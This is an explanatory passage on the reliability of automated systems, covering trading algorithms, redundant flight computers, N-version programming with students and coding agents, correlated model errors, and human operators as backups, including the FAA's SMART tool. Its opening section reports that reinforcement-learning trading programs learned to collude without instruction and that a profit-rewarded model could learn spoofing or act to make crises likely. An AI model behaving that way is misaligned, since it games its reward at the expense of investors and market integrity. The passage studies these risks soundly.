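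Limits are far less useful against harm caused by orders that look ordinary. Suppose a program is trying to buy shares that trade at €20. It places twenty sell orders of 2,000 shares each just above that price. Other traders expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The program then buys 2,000 shares at €19.97 and cancels its sell orders. This manipulation is called spoofing. Every order is within the limits in the earlier table, and the cancelled ones never create a position. A model rewarded only for profit could learn to do this without being instructed to. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance of all orders for signs of manipulation, but the alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day. The FCA found that some firms had neglected these systems and that others had a few people handling a large volume of alerts.

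Trading programs can also learn to avoid competing with each other. For example, two programs might act as dealers and earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. If both charge a gap of four cents and split 100 trades of 100 shares a minute, each earns $200 a minute. If one cuts its gap to three cents, it wins all the trades and earns $300. If the other then cuts its gap to one cent and the first has to match it, each earns only $50 a minute. Undercutting therefore gains $100 in the first minute and loses $150 in every minute of retaliation. After enough trial and error, both programs may settle at four cents, and investors pay more than they would if the programs competed.

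Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which reinforcement-learning programs traded on private information about a share's value. The programs earned more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to collude. In some markets they learned to trade cautiously and to punish a rival whose trading moved the price too far. In others, where random price swings were large, they all learned to avoid aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses, which also kept profits high without any threat of punishment.

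The simulated market was much simpler than a real one and stayed the same while the programs learned, so the result shows that such collusion is possible but not that it is common. Order limits would not have detected it, because the programs colluded by trading less. Competition law may not cover it either, because it usually requires an agreement.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that AI could lead to collusion or manipulation that no person intended or knew about. It said a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and sell together under stress.

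If fifty firms each sold $40 million of futures within a few minutes, each might be well within its own limits, but together they would sell $2 billion, slightly more than the program of May 2010 sold before the pause. Each firm sees only its own orders, so the exchange's price bands and halts are the only limits that respond to the total. The 2010 pause worked because buyers returned within seconds. If the firms that would normally buy were using the same models as the sellers, trading could resume after a halt with no more buyers than before.

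## Redundant channels and the faults they share

Fifty trading firms that rely on the same model will tend to go wrong together, even though each has its own staff, computers and limits. Engineers face the same problem when they build backups. They add redundancy, meaning more than one channel that can do the same job, so that the service continues if one fails. The benefit depends on how often the channels fail at the same time, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

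### Voting among three channels

Suppose three computers each work out how far to move an aircraft's elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. A simple device called a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them share. Each computer is wrong on a given demand with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if two computers are wrong and one is right, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are wrong. The probability of failure is therefore

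3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million, and a single computer fails more than 300 times as often. The formula slightly overstates the failure rate because it assumes that two wrong computers always defeat the vote. If their wrong answers differ, the voter can still detect that no two answers match. But voting is less reliable than a single computer if each computer is wrong more often than it is right. With p at 0.6, the vote fails 65% of the time.

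Comparing two computers shows when they disagree but not which one is right. That is enough for a railway, which can turn its signals red whenever the two differ. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers need a way to keep it flying when its computers disagree.

| Arrangement, with p = 0.001 | Wrong answers acted on, per million demands | Stops, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1,000 | 0 |
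| Two computers that stop if they disagree | 1 | 1,998 |
| Three computers that vote | 3 | 0 |

These figures all assume that the computers fail independently. In practice one cause, such as a power cut, a flooded equipment room or a programming mistake that all three share, may disable several channels together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for it is to assume that a fixed share of each channel's failures strikes every channel at once. If the share is 5%, then 0.00005 of the 0.001 is common to all three computers, and the other 0.00095 remains independent. The vote now fails with probability

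0.00005 + 3 × 0.00095² ≈ 0.000053,

or about 5 in 100,000. That is nearly 18 times worse than the estimate without common causes, and almost all of it comes from the 5%. Adding computers therefore achieves very little.

| Arrangement | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| Three computers, no common causes | 3 |
| Three computers, 5% common causes | 53 |
| Five computers, 5% common causes | 50 |
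| Three computers, 1% common causes | 13 |
| Three computers, each ten times more reliable, 5% common causes | 5 |

If 5% of a channel's failures also disable all the others, adding channels can reduce the failure rate to no less than a twentieth of a single channel's. Engineers can estimate this share for pumps and valves from maintenance records. Software has few such records, so the designers of flight computers try to reduce the share by making the channels different from each other, an approach called diversity.

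### What Airbus and Boeing make different

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two computers that mainly control the elevators and ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft) and three that mainly control the spoilers, panels on top of the wings. Each computer contains two channels with separately written software. One calculates the command, and the other recalculates it as a check. If the two answers differ by more than a set margin, the computer shuts itself down and another takes over. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this a diverse self-checking pair and notes that the replacement runs a different mix of software functions.

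The two types of computer come from different manufacturers and use different processors. If a fault disabled all the elevator and aileron computers, the spoiler computers could still move the elevators and roll the aircraft with the spoilers. If all five computers failed, the pilots could keep the aircraft under control with the rudder and the trim wheel, which have mechanical links, while they tried to restart the computers.

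Boeing took a different approach with the 777, which has three main flight computers with three lanes each. The lanes use three makes of processor and three different compilers (programs that translate source code into processor instructions), but all nine run the same source code. This protects the aircraft against a defective processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in the source code. To guard against such mistakes, Boeing relied on careful development, the approach behind DO-178C, and on a simpler path that lets the pilots' controls bypass the main computers.

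Redundant computers also need redundant sensors, which MCAS did not use. The designers of both aircraft had to decide which failures justified the expense of diversity. The operators of Britain's air traffic control made the same kind of decision about much more mundane software.

### One flight plan, two shutdowns

NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, uses a program to convert incoming flight plans into a form its controllers' system can read. The program handles about 800 plans an hour at busy times. It stopped on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened.

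At 8:32 a.m. the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had added waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does. To find where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, the program searched the expanded route for a waypoint that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected two that Eurocontrol had added and reached DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

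The program treated this as a sign of corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep bad information from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same calculation and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the review panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. NATS uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but it considered a second flight-plan program too expensive to develop and assure. Neither company knew of an air traffic organisation that had one.

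It is uncertain whether a second program would have helped. NATS had foreseen duplicate waypoint names and specified how to handle them, but Frequentis Comsoft left that logic out because the code was more complex than it had expected. A second team might have had the same difficulty. A cheaper remedy would have been to keep the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were at fault, and that losing a plan could leave controllers without data on an aircraft.

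Restarting the system did not help either. The plan stayed at the front of a queue, so the program received it again each time engineers reconnected the program. After about four hours, NATS contacted the manufacturer, whose engineers worked out within about half an hour how to remove the plan. Meanwhile, staff entered flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour. According to NATS, automatic processing resumed at about 2:30 p.m., and the last restrictions on flights ended at 6:03 p.m.

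Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so the shutdowns protected the aircraft, but they also made the system unavailable. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Staffing the manual backup to replace 80% of the lost capacity would have required about 200 more people and £10.75 million a year, which the panel agreed was not justified.

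The program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, none with this combination of waypoints. A record that long shows, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than one plan in five million stops the program. At around three million plans a year, that still allows a shutdown every 20 months. The backup ran the same software, so it did not make shutdowns less frequent.

### A backup that is already in use

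The American outage of 21 September 2026 had a different cause. Air traffic controllers in Philadelphia, whose area includes Newark airport, lost radar and communications for hours. According to *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems* (Funk, 2026), no commercial flights landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. to just after 5:20 p.m. Officials said at first that the main communications line had failed that morning, and that when the system tried to switch to the backup line, staff found construction workers had cut it.

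Reuters' *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup* gives the FAA's later account. The main circuit had produced error messages, so on 20 September the FAA moved its traffic to the backup line to let a contractor look for the fault. The next day another contractor, working for New Jersey Transit, accidentally cut that line. About 9,500 US flights were delayed or cancelled that day.

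On this account, the two lines were lost for separate reasons. The facility had only one line in use for about a day, and an unrelated fault on that line was enough to cause the outage. If construction crews cut a given line once in five years, the chance of losing it on a particular day is about 1 in 1,800. A facility that maintenance leaves on one line for a day each month would then have an outage about once every 150 years, and a network of 20 such facilities would have one every seven or eight years. A third line would greatly reduce this risk, but only if it followed a different route, because one excavator can cut two cables in the same trench.

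Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. The same Philadelphia facility lost radar and radio for 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. An FAA official told a Senate panel that after the main line failed, the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do" (Bloomberg Government, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). Suppose again that a backup breaks once in five years. If an alarm sounds and technicians repair it within a day, it is unavailable about 0.05% of the time. If technicians check it only once a year, a fault will go unnoticed for six months on average, and the backup will be unavailable about 10% of the time. Operators of critical equipment therefore switch to their backups at regular intervals.

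### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Hardware backups work well against hardware faults because parts wear out at different times. A program does not wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes. In the 1970s Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately from the same specification and a voter compares the results. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, the voting formula applies to software too.

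In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that condition, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program reads radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. The experimenters accepted a version once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs. An answer counted as correct only if it matched that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

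The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 10,000 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. They did so 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first also failed on every input where this mistake made the second fail. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson first identified appeared at both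 universities. The most experienced real-time programmer among the students made several mistakes that others also made.

### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the experiment had used a casual process and classroom programmers, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In their view, a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults, and their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found very few identical faults.

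In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults, but that different faults can also make versions fail on the same input, which defeats a voter. The Los Angeles group had not published the statistics needed to test for independence. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ than the six-page specification in the missile experiment. A NASA project with 20 versions, developed by a method close to the critics' own, had reached the same conclusion about independence as Knight and Leveson.

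They had a good case that versions do not fail independently, but their own data are more favourable to voting than the dispute suggests. A single version failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a vote among three versions failed about 40 times. Voting therefore reduced failures roughly 17-fold, although independence would have reduced them to about one in a million. The simple common-cause model gives about the same result if the shared portion of failures is 6%.

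The gains in other experiments varied widely. Bishop reports that the average trio of versions in the NASA project reduced failures only fourfold compared with a single version. In a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process, the improvement was about thirteenfold, or about 58-fold if the voting system's ability to correct errors is included. None of these results comes close to showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and Knight and Leveson said nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee such a rate.

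### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why independence is unlikely, even if the programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. For any input, imagine every program that competent teams might write, and let θ be the share of them that would get this input wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals

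(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in all other cases two programs will fail together more often than that.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each program has a 0.1 probability of failing on each of the remaining 1%. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. A majority vote among three programs fails on 280 inputs in a million instead of three, so a single program fails less than four times as often as the vote. The programs are as independent as their developers could make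 them, and their failures on any given hard input are unrelated. Their failures are still correlated overall because all the programs receive the hard inputs at the same time.

Programs can fail together even on inputs that are not intellectually difficult. Bishop describes programs that calculate several conditions and raise an alarm if any of them is true. An error in one condition has no effect while another condition is true, because the alarm sounds anyway. Errors in different programs therefore show up on the same inputs, those for which all the other conditions are false. If one input in 100 is like this, unrelated errors will cause joint failures about 100 times as often as a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts. Knight and Leveson's missile program contained many such combinations of conditions, so it may have been close to a worst case.

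Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the theory to teams that use different methods, since inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. If each method fails on 1% of inputs and the two sets never overlap, the programs will never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Bishop found a small example in a project on reactor protection software. When a certain function failed in one program, it always gave a 1 instead of a 0, and the matching function in the other program always failed the opposite way, so the two could never both be wrong. Nobody had planned this, and it is hard to see how a manager could arrange it deliberately.

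Different methods still do not protect against mistakes in a shared specification. In the reactor project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three versions, and comparing them revealed only faults caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failures in airliner software also trace back to requirements, and separate teams would reproduce those mistakes. Bishop therefore suggests making the channels do different things where possible. The Canadian-designed CANDU nuclear reactor has two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, and no voter has to compare their answers. If engineers overlook something about one mechanism, the other may still stop the reactor.

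### Programs written by coding agents

N-version programming never became common, partly because hiring several teams is expensive. AI coding agents, which write and test programs from instructions in ordinary language, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with the original specification, the same 200-test entry requirement and a million random inputs. They generated programs using 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 AI models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry tests.

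| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions should fail, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one version, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote, per million inputs | about 40 | 131 |

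The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting reduced their failures only about threefold, compared with about 17-fold for the students. That gain depended heavily on one very poor version, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the average of 387 failures per version. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Discarding that one program would have achieved much of the benefit of voting.

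Most of what remained was a single mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The difference is large when the points are almost in a line. If the outer two are 10 metres apart and the middle one is a metre off the line between them, a circle with a radius of 5 metres contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13 metres.

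The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs and in programs from several companies' models, even though using different languages and models was supposed to provide diversity. Voting removed less common mistakes but not this one. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 68% never failed, and none failed more than 419 times. The trios that did fail did so about 415 times on average, which suggests that nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the same flaw.

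Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. They are right that a trio is a safer choice than one program picked at random. But the experiment covers one small, famous problem that has been in published papers for decades, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 competition problems in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they simulated votes among three and five programs. Reliability, which counts a program as correct only if it passes every test, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for three and 0.91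 for five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

The choice of model made the most difference. When all three programs came from one model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped slightly, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all. The programs' failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

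Nogueira and colleagues then inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns and so seemed diverse, but most failed for the same reason. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged within it. Programs that fail on different test inputs may therefore fail together on an untested input.

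No pair of models was as reliable as the best model alone. The strongest pair scored 0.97, and one of its members scored 0.98 alone. Adding a weaker model to a vote can make the result less reliable, so a team with a fixed budget may do better to choose the best model and test its program thoroughly. The twelve models were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the stronger ones had failures less like those of other models. Newer models may therefore combine better, but they also make fewer mistakes for a vote to correct.

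### Trained models as redundant channels

In these experiments, AI wrote conventional programs that people could still read and test. The problem is more serious when the channels are trained models, such as two networks that both look for pedestrians. Such networks usually learn from similar images, labelled under similar rules. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others that had a different structure or were trained on different images. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that even networks with quite different designs tended to get the same images wrong.

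A 2025 study of several hundred language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. In the code experiment, however, stronger models were more distinctive. The two studies measured different tasks in different ways, and neither settles whether models' failures will become more or less alike as AI improves.

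Voting also requires answers that can be compared, but some tasks have several correct answers. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction, where either may go first but the channels have to agree on which. A driverless car with three learned planners could face the same problem at an obstacle. If one planner steers left, another steers right and the third brakes, no answer has a majority, and averaging the first two would steer the car into the obstacle. Engineers can avoid this by letting one planner choose and using the others only to check whether its choice is safe, but then the checkers must not miss the same hazards as the planner they check.

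Engineers can measure shared blind spots by running both channels on the same inputs and counting joint failures. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each fail on one image in 1,000. In 100,000 independent test images, each will fail about 100 times, and if their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.1. If they fail together on ten images, their joint failure rate is about one in 10,000. A test of this size can reveal such dependence but can't establish independence, because supporting a claim of one joint failure in a million would take about three million images with no joint failures. The pair is easier to defend than one detector of the same quality, but engineers still have to test the two together rather than multiply their failure rates.

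A radar is a more promising second channel than another network on the same camera, because inputs that are hard for the camera are often easy for the radar, and vice versa. But a child standing behind a parked van is hidden from the camera, the radar and the lidar.

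## Human operators as the backup

When every automatic channel has failed or shut itself down, the last backup is usually a human operator. To be a real safeguard, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have the time, authority and controls to act, and still have the necessary skill.

Missing any one of them is enough to fail. Suppose an operator has a 90% chance of noticing a problem, a 90% chance of understanding it once noticed, and so on through the list. The chance of a rescue is

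0.9⁵ = 59%,

so an operator who is good at every step still fails about four times in ten. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking down and did not notice the danger in time. Citigroup's trader had the time and the authority to stop, but misunderstood the order and overrode the warnings.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about factories, power stations and aircraft. She argued that designers automate jobs because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

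Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and people lose skills they do not use. It also requires a sense of what the system has been doing, which takes time to build up. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

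In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. She also thought that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Recent evidence from medicine supports her. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was not randomised, and the doctors were also doing more examinations in the second period, so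 fatigue may explain part of the drop.

Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to fly by hand and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

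### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot could not work without reliable airspeed readings, so it disconnected, as designed. The aircraft crashed into the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the captain was on his rest break and two co-pilots were at the controls. The crew only had to keep the aircraft level and leave the engines at a normal cruise setting, because the false readings lasted about a minute at most. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and, within a minute, stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The flight computers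 normally prevent a stall, but they had turned off that protection when the speed readings became unreliable.

The co-pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and they had full authority to act, but they never understood what was happening. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither of them mentioned it. The warning then stopped while the stall was at its worst, because the software discarded readings from the relevant sensors when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever the pilot did so, the speed reading recovered and the warning started again. The captain came back after about a minute and a half and could not make sense of the situation either.

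The co-pilots had never trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. But the BEA examined 13 earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way, and all 13 crews coped. Pilots are therefore a useful backup for this failure, though 13 cases are only enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that crews fail in fewer than about one in five such events.

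European regulators ordered airlines to replace that type of probe. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, much as Bainbridge had recommended. That year it also issued a rule requiring airline pilots to practise full stalls in a simulator from 2019.

### The 737 MAX

MCAS, the function behind the two 737 MAX crashes, operated only when pilots were flying by hand. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor falsely showed the nose too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail. Boeing's safety case depended on the pilots recognising the unwanted movement and correcting it.

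In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that federal guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so it would have moved the tail about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten. If the pilots corrected it, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

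The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption under conditions that were too easy. Pilots in the simulator had to deal only with the tail movement. In a real flight, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

The crew of Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed safely.

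The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, had instructions that Boeing and the FAA had issued after the first crash. They switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. Their American and French counterparts agreed about its role but thought the report gave too little weight to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at take-off power.

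The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator, which Boeing had persuaded regulators was unnecessary. Training improves the backup, but the changes to MCAS probably matter more, because they make it much less likely that pilots will need to rescue the aircraft.

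### Checking automated advice

Many AI tools only make suggestions, which a person accepts or rejects. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors had already trained in the use of AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's advice or ignore it. Half of the doctors received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors given the errors had an average diagnostic score of 73%, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their training did not fully protect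 the doctors from the faulty advice.

Experience helps operators catch a system's errors, but not enough to make them a reliable backup. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
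| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Wrong suggestions were common in both experiments, appearing in half of the affected doctors' cases and on 12 of 40 mammograms. People have even less reason to stay alert when a tool is seldom wrong.

A person can also make the outcome worse by rejecting good advice. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to trust it.

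### The FAA's SMART tool

SMART, the congestion tool that the FAA launched around Washington on 21 September 2026, suggests routes and timings based on about 200 streams of data, including weather, schedules and staffing. Traffic managers, who plan the flow of aircraft across whole regions, decide whether to use its suggestions. Controllers keep aircraft apart using separate systems.

The FAA says local leaders can accept or decline each of the tool's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, which built the tool, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision". He argues that managers currently plan with worse predictions than the map apps on their phones provide. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new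 AI tool* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool "dumb AI".

On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said he had learned that controllers had no part in designing it and were not trained before it came into use (Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*). The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had not taken part in the "design, testing, or implementation" of SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers. Talking with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). He still joined a request for a pause later in October and asked for feedback from controllers and independently verified testing (FedScoop, *House Democrats push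 FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

The FAA has made little public about how it tested SMART. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They asked how accurate SMART's models were, how it performed in severe weather or with missing data, and what would count as success in its 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days into that period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that control traffic between airports. Two weeks later, a group of House Democrats wrote that they had still received nothing substantive showing that the FAA had validated it first, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

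Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, and had expanded it because aviation companies and others wanted to try it on more routes. He said a safety officer was working on the project. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show the tool was ready to expand, he named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

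The five conditions give a mixed picture of the traffic managers as a safeguard.

| Condition | In the tool's favour | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People see each suggestion before anyone acts on it | Whether a bad suggestion looks any different from a good one |
| Understand | Managers know their own airspace | Whether they can tell which of the 200 data streams led to a suggestion |
| Time | Much of the planning happens hours or days ahead | How many suggestions each manager has to review |
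| Authority | Local leaders can refuse | Whether staff can override a suggestion that their leaders have accepted |
| Skill | Today's managers learned to plan without the tool | Whether their successors will |

The FAA has a good argument about collisions. If a manager approves a poor route, a controller still has to keep aircraft on that route apart, without relying on SMART. The two safeguards are not completely separate, though, because a plan that sends too many aircraft through one area adds to controllers' workload. The FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers in April, more than 1,500 below its target. The manager's approval is the main protection against delays and diversions.

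### When approval is a real check

A manager can check a suggestion independently by comparing it with information that the tool did not supply. Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights to Reagan National to divert. He thought SMART's forecasts could have helped. But if SMART's forecast is wrong and the manager looks only at SMART's display, the suggested route will look fine to the manager. Current radar, a pilot's report or a call to the controllers in that area could reveal the mistake.

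It also matters whether the manager chooses before or after seeing SMART's suggestion. Suppose the manager chooses first, SMART is wrong once in 100 suggestions, a manager working alone is wrong five times in 100, and their errors are unrelated.

| What the manager does | Bad plans, per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Approves every suggestion | 100 |
| Always follows their own choice | 500 |
| Acts only if the two agree, and otherwise asks a colleague | at most 5, plus the colleague's mistakes |

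Asking a colleague would be necessary in about 6% of cases, which is practical when planning happens hours ahead. But as the mammogram experiment shows, if the manager sees the system's suggestion first, the manager's errors are unlikely to be independent of the system's, unlike those of two flight computers.

Approval becomes routine when suggestions are frequent, nearly always right and slow to check. A manager who handles 100 suggestions in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. If one in 1,000 is bad, the manager will see a bad one about every ten shifts. The manager may never learn that it was bad if the only result is a delay that people blame on the weather. Trust also grows with use. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), an airline manager says Alaska Airlines' dispatchers were sceptical at first of a similar tool from the same company,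 and that it took a while to persuade them it was only an aid. Their acceptance makes the tool more useful, but does not show how often they would catch its mistakes.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether the tool is excellent or the manager is inattentive, since either can produce one. Airport security has the same problem with baggage screeners because they rarely see a real weapon, so its software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures to measure how many they catch. The FAA could similarly plant bad suggestions in simulated shifts. If managers caught 30 out of 30 independent planted errors, that would show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind.

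## Incident reports, software updates and retraining

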